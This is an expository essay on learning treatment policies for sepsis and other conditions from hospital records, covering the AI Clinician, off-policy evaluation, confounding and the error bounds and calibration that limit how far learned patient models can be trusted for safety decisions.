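The best-known attempt dates from 2018, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital, 80% of them for training, and kept 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals for a final test. The method had five steps:

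1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Sort all these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, and treat each group as a state.
3. Define 25 actions by combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors.
4. Count how often each action led from each state to every other state.
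5. Give a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.

The fourth step produces a world model in the strict sense. If $N$ counts the cases in the records,

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

There are 18,750 combinations of state and action. About 13,700 training admissions with roughly 14 steps each provide an average of ten or eleven examples per combination, but combinations with unusual doses have far fewer.

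The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Doctors in the test hospitals gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. They also found that deaths were rarest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have chosen.

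Imperial College London announced the result in an article headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. In it, Wighton wrote that the system had learned from the records of about 100,000 patients, but most of those records were used only to test it.

### Estimating the value of an untested policy

No patient had been treated by the AI Clinician, so its score of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from data collected under another. The usual method is importance sampling. It gives each recorded patient a weight,

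$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy, and $a_t$ is the treatment the patient actually received at step $t$. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's choices count for more. The weighted average of their outcomes is the estimate.

If the new policy picks a single dose at each step, a patient whose doctor chose a different dose even once gets zero weight. Suppose doctors choose the policy's dose 60% of the time. The probability that they agree with the policy at all of 13 steps is $0.6^{13}$, or about 0.13%, so only about five of 3,855 patients would have nonzero weight.

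Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how serious this is in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar system on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had any weight in the estimate, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

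For the evaluation, the AI Clinician's designers made their policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%, so every patient keeps some weight. But if the 1% is spread evenly, a single treatment decision that differs from the policy's preferred action still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

Under one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. Only patients who received neither treatment match this policy, and most of them were never very ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another paper on sepsis treatment, avoids off-policy evaluation altogether for this reason.

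The claim that deaths were rarest when doctors agreed with the system is no stronger. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, and got the expected U-shaped curve, lowest where the gap was zero. But a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar curves, because sicker patients receive larger doses and are more likely to die.

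It helps to translate the AI Clinician's scores into deaths. Its designers discounted rewards by 1% per step, so if a fraction $m$ of patients die and stays last about 14 steps, the value is roughly

$$0.99^{14}\times(100-200m)\approx 87-174m$$

The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the test hospitals, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1.4%. If these estimates were right, the policy would have prevented more than nine in ten deaths by adjusting two treatments that doctors already use. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim this, and called for prospective trials, but such a large benefit is a reason to doubt the estimate.

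Three of the AI Clinician's authors had also signed the critique by Gottesman and colleagues, which appeared several months before the AI Clinician paper. Jeter and colleagues published a harsher critique in 2019. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the never-treat policy does well because only the healthiest patients count towards its score. They argued that this cannot explain their own result, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That is a fair answer to the charge that the system had simply learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

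### How confounding makes a good drug look deadly

Even with unlimited data, a learner can misjudge a treatment's effect. For example, a hypothetical drug might reduce deaths by a fifth in both mild and severe sepsis. If doctors give it to most severe patients and few mild ones, a learner that ignores severity could conclude that the drug increases deaths.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
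|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sepsis | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Severe sepsis | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 364 (36.4%) | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) |

The drug helps at every level of severity, but in the bottom row it seems to almost quadruple the death rate. A learner without data on severity would stop giving the drug and predict that 9.5% of patients would die. In fact 27.5% would die, compared with 23% under the doctors' current practice.

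If the records include severity, statisticians can correct the error by comparing like with like and then averaging over the whole population:

$$P(\text{death if all are treated})=\sum_g P(g)\,P(\text{death}\mid\text{treated},g)$$

where $g$ is the severity group. Here the result is 22% with the drug and 27.5% without it.

The AI Clinician's 48 variables were meant to allow this kind of comparison. But Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder. A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and act on it without writing it down. Grouping patients into states can also discard information that the records do contain. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

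Doctors' intentions cause a similar problem. When a patient is certain to die, doctors may stop vasopressors to avoid prolonging the death, and a naive algorithm could learn that stopping them killed the patient. The AI Clinician's designers tried to remove such cases by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours.

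### Accurate forecasts and wrong answers to "what if"

A model that leaves out severity would still predict the invented patients' death rates correctly, at 36.4% for treated patients and 9.5% for untreated ones, as long as doctors kept choosing treatments in the same way. The predictions would fail only when somebody used them to change treatment.

The AI Clinician's model passed a test of this kind. Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' policy, but gives little information about what would happen under the AI Clinician's.

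Testing "what if" predictions requires cases in which something other than the patient's condition changed the treatment. A randomised trial is the clearest example. Qazi and colleagues also suggest comparing carefully matched groups and using natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the patient's control determine who gets which treatment.

### Treatments and patients missing from the records

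A learner that looks for the best action also tends to find actions that were lucky. Suppose 40% of patients in some state die whatever dose they get, and the records contain eight unusual doses, each given to three patients. The probability that all three patients survive on at least one of these doses is

$$1-(1-0.6^3)^8\approx 86\%$$

So the learner will probably find a dose with a perfect record, though it is no better than the others. If five patients had received each dose, the probability of finding such a dose would still be 48%.

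When a treatment never appears in the records, the learner has to guess its effect. Gottesman and colleagues saw their system recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records showed that aggressive treatment often ended in death and contained almost no cases of minimal treatment for these patients, so the algorithm favoured the option with no recorded bad outcomes.

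The AI Clinician's designers tried to avoid this by ignoring transitions they had seen fewer than five times. In their 2019 reply, they reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. States had about 260 recorded snapshots on average, so 5% is about 13 snapshots in an average state.

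Restricting actions doesn't solve the whole problem. A policy might give slightly less fluid than usual at every step for three days. Each dose would be common in the records, but the patient could end up in a condition that no recorded patient was in, where no data would support the model's predictions.

### Penalising doses that doctors know to be unsafe

One remedy is to add knowledge that the records lack. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With clinicians' help, they defined four hazardous choices and checked how often doctors had made them.

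| Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 54% |
| Maximum fluid despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37% |

They then retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice. Doctors had made 21,489 such choices over 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

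This is a modest gain for choices that the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes as unquestionably dangerous. The article notes that the original system had no hard rules against obviously dangerous decisions. A penalty can still allow them because, as Zhao warned, other gains can outweigh it. A shield that barred the four choices would have reduced the count to zero.

One argument for flexibility is that some of the doctors' choices may have been right. Festor and colleagues note that doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose in patients with bleeding around the brain. They also suspect that some patients with untreated low blood pressure were at the end of life. Referring these cases to a doctor would allow for exceptions without leaving the decision to the optimiser. At the time, the team planned to test how clinicians respond to the system's advice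 in a simulated intensive-care unit.

### Dead ends

Another approach looks for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* describes Dead-end Discovery, a method presented in 2021. A medical dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next.

The learner receives a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount for time. Under these rewards, the best achievable value of treatment $a$ in state $s$, written $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is minus the lowest possible probability of death after that treatment, assuming the best care from then on. A policy is "secure" if it obeys

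$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with perfect care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This limit is weaker than the threshold test, which would bar the treatment altogether. The method needs much less data, because showing that a treatment is bad is easier than finding the best of 25. Microsoft says the reduction is provably exponential.

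The researchers applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from the Boston database. It rarely flagged patients who survived, but it flagged the others increasingly often as they neared death. More than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died looked potentially harmful 24 hours before death. With strict thresholds, 2.7% of these patients appeared to have entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death. With looser thresholds, close to 10% did.

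These results are good evidence that the method can recognise patients who are likely to die. They are weaker evidence that treatment put those patients in danger, because doctors give certain treatments mainly to dying patients. In the invented example above, a learner without data on severity would flag the helpful drug as dangerous. Microsoft states that the system is for research only and that nobody has studied how its warnings affect care.

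### OGSRL

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses patient states that are missing from the records. Its method, OGSRL, keeps both the treatments and the patient's predicted condition close to what the records contain.

It first trains a "guardian", a classifier $g(s,a)$ that equals 1 when a combination of state and action lies outside the data and 0 when it lies inside. It then searches a learned patient model for the policy with the highest reward, subject to

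$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h}\gamma^h g(s_h,a_h)\right]\le c$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $c$ limits how much the policy may stray. The sum covers the whole course of treatment, so the limit also rules out a series of ordinary doses that leads somewhere unfamiliar. Two further limits come from medical knowledge. They discourage policies that let blood oxygen fall below 92% or urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour.

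Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays. The table compares it with conservative Q-learning, a common method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions but does not restrict states.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Average estimated reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 73 | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 93 | 4.9% |
| OGSRL without the guardian | under 0.01% | 8 | not given |
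| OGSRL | 55% | 111 | 1.4% |

The third row shows the same algorithm without the guardian. It almost never agreed with doctors, and its vasopressor changes were about 12 times as large as theirs. It still had its medical limits on oxygen and urine output, but these alone did not stop it from drifting away from the data.

The estimated mortality is much less convincing. It would mean preventing 78% of deaths, and as with the AI Clinician, it comes from records of patients treated by doctors. Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the policy is likely to stay within the region the records cover and to come close to the best policy there. But the proof relies on the learned model becoming accurate in that region, and confounding can prevent this however much data there is. In the invented example, all four combinations of severity and treatment are well represented in the records,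 so the guardian would allow withholding the drug.

Because OGSRL stays close to the records, it also can't evaluate new treatments. Before a drug's first human trial, there are no records of patients taking it, so every dose lies outside the data.

### medDreamer

Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *medDreamer*, which lets a learner explore freely inside a patient model trained on the records of 21,233 sepsis patients. medDreamer uses gaps in a patient's record as information, since doctors tend to order fewer tests for patients they are not worried about. Many other systems fill those gaps with guesses.

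The policy first trains on real patient histories, each extended by ten imagined steps, and then trains entirely on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

Xu and colleagues estimate mortality at 14.25% for medDreamer and about 23.4% for doctors. These figures warrant caution because the printed 95% confidence interval for medDreamer starts at 14.6%, above the estimate. The paper also reports a fall of 11.19 percentage points, but its two estimates differ by only about 9.2 points.

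The method behind the estimate is a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues plotted mortality against expected reward for patients treated by doctors, then read off the mortality at medDreamer's expected reward. This assumes the same relationship would hold under a policy that treats patients differently. The learner also searches for treatments the model rates highly, so it will find ones the model overrates. Gottesman and colleagues had already seen this when they calculated their policy's value inside their own learned model and got a higher result than if every patient had survived a stay of normal length.

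In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained only on imagined patients scored as well as one that had first trained on real histories. They take this as a sign that the model is good, and it may be. But the result would look the same if the scoring method could not detect the benefit of staying close to real patients.

### When to start vasopressin

Learning from past records is more likely to work when the question is narrower, such as when to start vasopressin. Doctors may add this second vasopressor when the usual one, norepinephrine, is not enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start it. Their study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by the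 European intensive-care society, the study used 3,608 of these patients' records for training and the rest for validation.

Lesnick, who reviewed the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, gives the main results:

| | Learned rule | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median start after the onset of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

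After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

This is far more plausible than a policy that prevents nine deaths in ten. The rule concerns one drug and one decision, so more patients are likely to match it by chance, and the researchers tested it in hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Confounding is still possible. For example, doctors who start vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner, and adjustment corrects only for recorded differences.

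Earlier evidence gives some reason for caution. The Bottom Line's clinical appraisal *OVISS* notes that previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, though they did not test this rule and so do not refute it. A later observational study, discussed in SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, suggests that outcomes depend mainly on how severe the shock is, more than on any particular time limit for starting the drug.

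Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care specialist quoted by CHEST Physician, said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick called the study interesting but not yet a reason to change practice. The researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the rule or to usual care would address the confounding. It would also expose patients to some risk, though doctors already know vasopressin well and the trial would test only when to start it.

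### Medical world models in 2026

Sepsis is typical of the wider field. In their July 2026 review, Fan and colleagues found that most medical world models were retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. Only 14 of the screened studies met their strict definition, which required a study to test a learned model of how a patient or environment changes over time. The model did not have to simulate the effects of different treatments, so even fewer of the studies may have models that could compare two drugs. However, the screening was partly automated, and Fan and colleagues do not present it as exhaustive.

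In a 2025 review, Qazi and colleagues sort models into four levels: forecasting, forecasting the effects of a given action, comparing alternative actions to support a decision, and planning or control. Most of the systems they reviewed were at the first two levels. Ruling out a dangerous treatment requires at least the second level, with causally correct predictions.

In MeWM, a 2025 system for planning liver cancer treatment, one part proposes treatments based on the patient's scans and records. Another generates a three-dimensional image of the tumour as it might look after each treatment, and the system uses these images to choose a treatment. A doctor can inspect these images more easily than a table of probabilities, but a realistic image can still show the wrong outcome. If doctors gave the strongest treatment mainly to patients with the most aggressive tumours, a model trained on the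 resulting scans could learn to predict large tumours after strong treatment.

A more basic problem, according to Qazi and colleagues, is that few medical world models outside robotics define treatments precisely, with doses, units, timing and safety limits. A model that represents a treatment only as "chemotherapy" cannot distinguish a safe dose from a lethal one.

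## How accurate the model must be

A safety threshold of 5% protects patients only if the model's predicted risks are accurate to within a few percentage points. This is a modest requirement for a single dose, but over a treatment with many decisions, small errors in each prediction can add up to more than 5%.

### Errors over many steps

One way to measure a model's error at a single step is the total variation distance between the real distribution of next states, $p$, and the predicted one, $\hat p$. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event $E$:

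$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)=\max_E|p(E)-\hat p(E)|=\frac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|$$

Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action that comes up during treatment. Harm at the next step is one of the events this distance covers, so the model's predicted probability of it is off by at most $\varepsilon$.

For longer plans, picture a real patient and a simulated patient who start in the same state and get the same treatment. It is possible to match up their random outcomes so that, while they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that they part at any one step is then at most $\varepsilon$, and the chance that they part within $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. Until they part, either both have suffered harm or neither has. Therefore

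$$|P_H(\text{harm})-\hat P_H(\text{harm})|\le H\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 24 decisions, which is four days of care at one decision every four hours, the error in the predicted risk can reach 24 percentage points. A plan with a predicted risk of 4% would pass the 5% threshold, though the bound allows a true risk of 28%. Lowering the threshold by 24 points to allow for this error would rule out every plan, because the threshold would be negative. To keep the error within one percentage point, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0004.

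The exact worst case is slightly better. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the overlap between the real and predicted distributions after $H$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. The error in the predicted risk is therefore at most $1-0.99^{24}$, or about 21%. A two-state example in the paper reaches this bound. In medical terms, suppose a model predicts that a healthy patient always stays healthy, while real patients have a 1% chance of permanent injury at every step. The model is 99% right at each step and predicts no risk over the four days, but about 21% of patients are injured.

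### The simulation lemma

The bound on harm is a special case of a standard result, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced. It states that if a model's transition probabilities and rewards are close enough to the real ones, any policy earns nearly the same total reward in both. In the form that Lobel and Parr start from, with rewards between 0 and 1,

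$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ are the policy's real and predicted values, $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the rewards, and each later reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the plan. The second term grows with roughly its square, because a wrong turn can cost reward at every later step. Harm that counts only once gives the milder $H\varepsilon$.

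Kearns and Singh's learner needs an accurate model only in "known" states, where it has tried every action many times. It treats all other states as a single state that gives no reward. A medical version could count that state as harm, which would rule out any plan likely to lead into it. But in their analysis, halving the acceptable error multiplies the required number of tries by 16. The learner also deliberately seeks out unknown states when it can't do well enough in the known ones, which a hospital could not allow.

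In practice the errors are often much smaller than these bounds. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof keeps adding new errors even after the model has already misplaced all of the probability. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, $H\varepsilon$ reaches 100% after 100 steps, but the true worst case is 63%. Even the 63% figure assumes that every error makes the model understate the risk of harm. A model that confuses two harmless glucose levels can have a large total variation error and still predict harm perfectly. Other errors overstate the risk and partly cancel those that understate it.

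The worst error may also be in a state the patient never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions a policy visits. Frequent measurement also helps, as in insulin control, but it doesn't help the patients in the two-state example, who look healthy until the injury.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that developers have to change what they train the model to get right, because better analysis can't remove the growth of errors over time.

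### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers usually train a model to be right on average over the recorded data, and rare events hardly affect an average. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, a model that never predicts an injury is right 99.9% of the time. If 1% of the records involve a high dose, a model can be wrong about all of them and still be right 99% of the time, but a planner that chooses the high dose is relying on those wrong predictions.

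A model can also leave out facts that matter only for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, training a model to predict tumour size does little to make it track a patient's kidney function.

Realistic output does not show that a model is accurate either. In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) warn that a medical model can generate a convincing course of disease that is biologically wrong, such as a tumour that shrinks without treatment. They propose building in clinical constraints to exclude such predictions. The constraints would need checking too, because tumours do very occasionally shrink on their own.

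*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) compares how realistic a world model's predictions are with how good the resulting decisions are. The world models generate a video of what a robot arm will do after each possible action, and a planner picks the action whose video ends best. Decisions are scored by regret, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, the decisions with the sharpest videos were worse than the others. The 22% with the sharpest videos, by a standard measure, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

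### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner chooses plan $c$ when plan $b$ would have been safer. If $r$ is a plan's real risk and $\hat r$ its predicted risk, the planner must have seen $\hat r(c)\le\hat r(b)$. It follows that

$$r(c)-r(b)\le[r(c)-\hat r(c)]+[\hat r(b)-r(b)]$$

The extra risk to the patient is at most the amount by which the model underestimated the risk of $c$ plus the amount by which it overestimated the risk of $b$. Errors on the other plans make no difference, so the model could be perfect on 998 plans out of 1,000 and still lead the planner to a dangerous one.

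A planner is also more likely to pick a plan whose risk the model underestimates, because such plans look safer. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 20%, and the model's predictions are correct on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk, and the safety threshold is 10%.

| Plans compared | Average predicted risk of the chosen plan | Chance that at least one plan passes | True risk |
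|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 46% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 99.8% | 20% |

No plan should pass, but with 1,000 to choose from, one nearly always does. The effect grows slowly with the number of plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing among many answers from a language model, gives the classical result that the largest of $N$ standard normal errors averages at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. In practice, similar plans usually share errors, which weakens the effect.

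Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that estimates of a policy's benefit can be false even after the usual checks. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose assignments and to estimate their benefit, estimated employment gains of about 60%. Their theoretical examples show that false gains can appear even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, and when the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate data. One cause is that many methods pull estimates towards an average where data are scarce, so a rare and dangerous treatment can look as safe as a typical one.

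Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in one management journal, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. A policy may still be useful even if the estimate of its benefit is false. After seeing the criticism, one of the original refugee-matching teams showed real gains with a method that does not depend on a model.

Scoring more candidate actions helps when the training data cover them. In the block-pushing task, Kim and colleagues varied the share of training data with actions other than the default. At 5%, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30, but at 0.5%, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

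A stronger search method does not always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports tests of several planners in simulated navigation. All of them overestimated their reward by similar amounts, and there was no evidence that the paper's main planner, which follows the model's gradients, exploited errors more than random sampling did. Some of the overestimation came from how the reward estimates were trained.

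### Ensembles, penalties and abstention

One way to counter over-optimism is to train several models on the same task and use the most pessimistic prediction. Another is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score when the models' predictions for it vary widely. A more cautious system can abstain when it has too little data, leaving the decision to a doctor.

Kim and colleagues compared such methods on four tasks. The table gives average regret for three levels of data on non-default actions.

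| Method | 0.5% of data | 5% of data | 25% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| New data only | 0.44 | not used | not used |
| Penalty for varying predictions, one model | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Pessimistic estimate from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

CURE, the paper's own system, combines new data, a correction for rare actions and extra simulation. In the first column, every method except "no correction" had 300 additional recordings, which account for most of the improvement. In the other columns, the penalty did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Average regret may understate the penalty's value, because in medicine preventing a few disasters can be worthwhile even if many other choices become slightly worse.

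An ensemble can also fail if its members all make the same mistake, the weakness Young identified. Bastani and colleagues describe a pull towards the average that could cause such a mistake.

CURE decides when to abstain by comparing the planner's choice with each fixed action $b$:

$$\text{Cert}_b=\hat u_\pi-\hat u_b-\hat\varepsilon\,\|\hat\alpha_b-\hat\alpha_\pi\|$$

Here $\hat u_\pi$ and $\hat u_b$ are the predicted results of the planner's choice and of always taking $b$, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's measured error. The last factor tends to be large when the planner's choice or $b$ is rare in the data. CURE accepts the planner's choice only if no action $b$ could plausibly beat it by more than a small margin. In the block-pushing task, the decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. But only 22% passed overall, and only 4% where data on non-default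 actions were scarcest. A hospital system this strict would return most unusual cases to doctors. It would also be vulnerable to confounding, because it measures its error on records.

### Screening 1,000 actions

Suppose a model screens 1,000 candidate actions, of which 50 are hazardous. It catches 95% of the hazardous actions and clears 90% of the safe ones.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
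| Barred | 47.5 | 95 | 142.5 |
| Passed | 2.5 | 855 | 857.5 |

On average the model misses two or three hazards and bars 95 safe actions, which make up two-thirds of all the actions it bars. But the share of hazards among the actions still available falls 17-fold, from 5% to 0.3%.

That figure applies to a learner that chooses at random from the actions that passed. Over the 54 decisions of a nine-day stay in intensive care, even this learner would have a 15% chance of picking at least one hazard. A planner that chooses the action with the largest predicted benefit could do far worse. If the two or three missed hazards are powerful drugs that seem safe and unusually effective, it may choose one of them almost every time.

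False alarms also make up a larger share of the barred actions when hazards are rarer. If five of the 1,000 actions were hazardous instead of 50, about 95% of the barred actions would be safe. Doctors who see that many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower safety threshold catches more hazards but bars more useful treatments. The right balance depends on how bad each error is. If $C_M$ is the cost of harming a patient and $C_F$ is the cost of withholding a treatment that would have done no harm, then giving a treatment with a probability of harm $p$ has the lower expected cost when

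$$p\,C_M<(1-p)\,C_F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

The right-hand side is the best threshold. It is 5% if harm is 19 times as bad as withholding an action that would have been safe, and 1% if harm is 99 times as bad. The 25% limit in the five-dose trial corresponds to treating severe toxicity as three times as bad as withholding a dose the patient would have tolerated.

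The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 actions. Suppose a looser threshold catches 80% of hazards and allows 98% of safe actions, and a stricter one catches 99% and allows 70%. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, with each missed hazard counted as 5, 50 or 200 false alarms.

| Threshold | Missed hazards | False alarms | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 50 to 1 | Cost at 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
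| Loose | 10 | 19 | 69 | 519 | 2,019 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 95 | 107.5 | 220 | 595 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 285 | 287.5 | 310 | 385 |

The middle threshold is best when a missed hazard is between about 10 and 95 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio varies from person to person. Someone with a fatal cancer and no other treatment has much more to lose from a false alarm than a healthy volunteer, who gains nothing medically from taking the drug.

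### Calibration on new patients

The formula for the best threshold assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 50 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5% suffer harm. The model must also predict higher risks for dangerous treatments than for safe ones. A model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but doesn't do this.

A model can also lose its calibration when the patients change. The drug in an earlier example seriously harms 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 50% of those with failing ones. In a hospital where 10% of patients have failing kidneys, a model with no data on kidney function would correctly give the average patient a risk of 6.8%. If the hospital next door has 30% such patients, the true average there is

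$$0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.50=16.4\%$$

but the model would still predict 6.8%. With a threshold of 10%, it would wrongly pass the drug. A model that included a kidney test would stay accurate in both hospitals.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in general. Its simulator is exactly right for past data but averages over a hidden factor. When that factor becomes more or less common, the simulator's predictions become wrong even though the mechanism has not changed.

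Developers check a model's calibration on the treatments doctors chose, but its risk predictions can still be too low for the treatments a planner chooses, even if the patients are the same. The planner selects treatments because their predicted risk is low, and those predictions are more likely to be underestimates.

Testing a model on patients from elsewhere catches some of these failures. Fan and colleagues report that researchers validated Delphi-2M, which was built on UK data, on 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting it. That is a strong test of its forecasts under ordinary care, but not of what would happen if the model chose the treatment. For decisions that unfold over time, Fan and colleagues also want calibrated uncertainty for a patient's whole predicted course, and prospective studies at several hospitals.

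### The circularity objection

One objection is that these checks require the data the model was supposed to make unnecessary. To confirm that the model is right about dose 4, someone apparently has to take dose 4. The strict accuracy required in the first example makes this problem worse, because by the rule of three, excluding an unpredicted risk of 0.0004 per step takes about 7,200 harm-free observations of the same action in the same kind of patient.

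Parikh and colleagues prove a version of the objection. They compare two worlds that differ only in the effects of actions the current policy never takes. Let $E$ be the event that a statistical test reports a difference, $P_0$ and $P_1$ the probabilities in the unchanged and changed worlds, and $N$ the number of times the learner takes one of the affected actions. Then

$$P_1(E)-P_0(E)\le P_0(N\ge1)$$

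A test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change therefore requires at least a 75% chance of taking one of those actions. Data on other actions cannot replace data on these, as in Young's two-region example.

A model's accuracy matters less for the actions it bars than for the ones it allows. Researchers can safely avoid a barred drug dose without confirming that it injures exactly 70% of patients, or even that it is dangerous. If the model bars a dose by mistake, patients lose a treatment. Researchers do need to check the actions the model allows, which is reasonably safe if the model is right about them. The danger is that the model has missed a hazard, which researchers may discover only when a patient is harmed.

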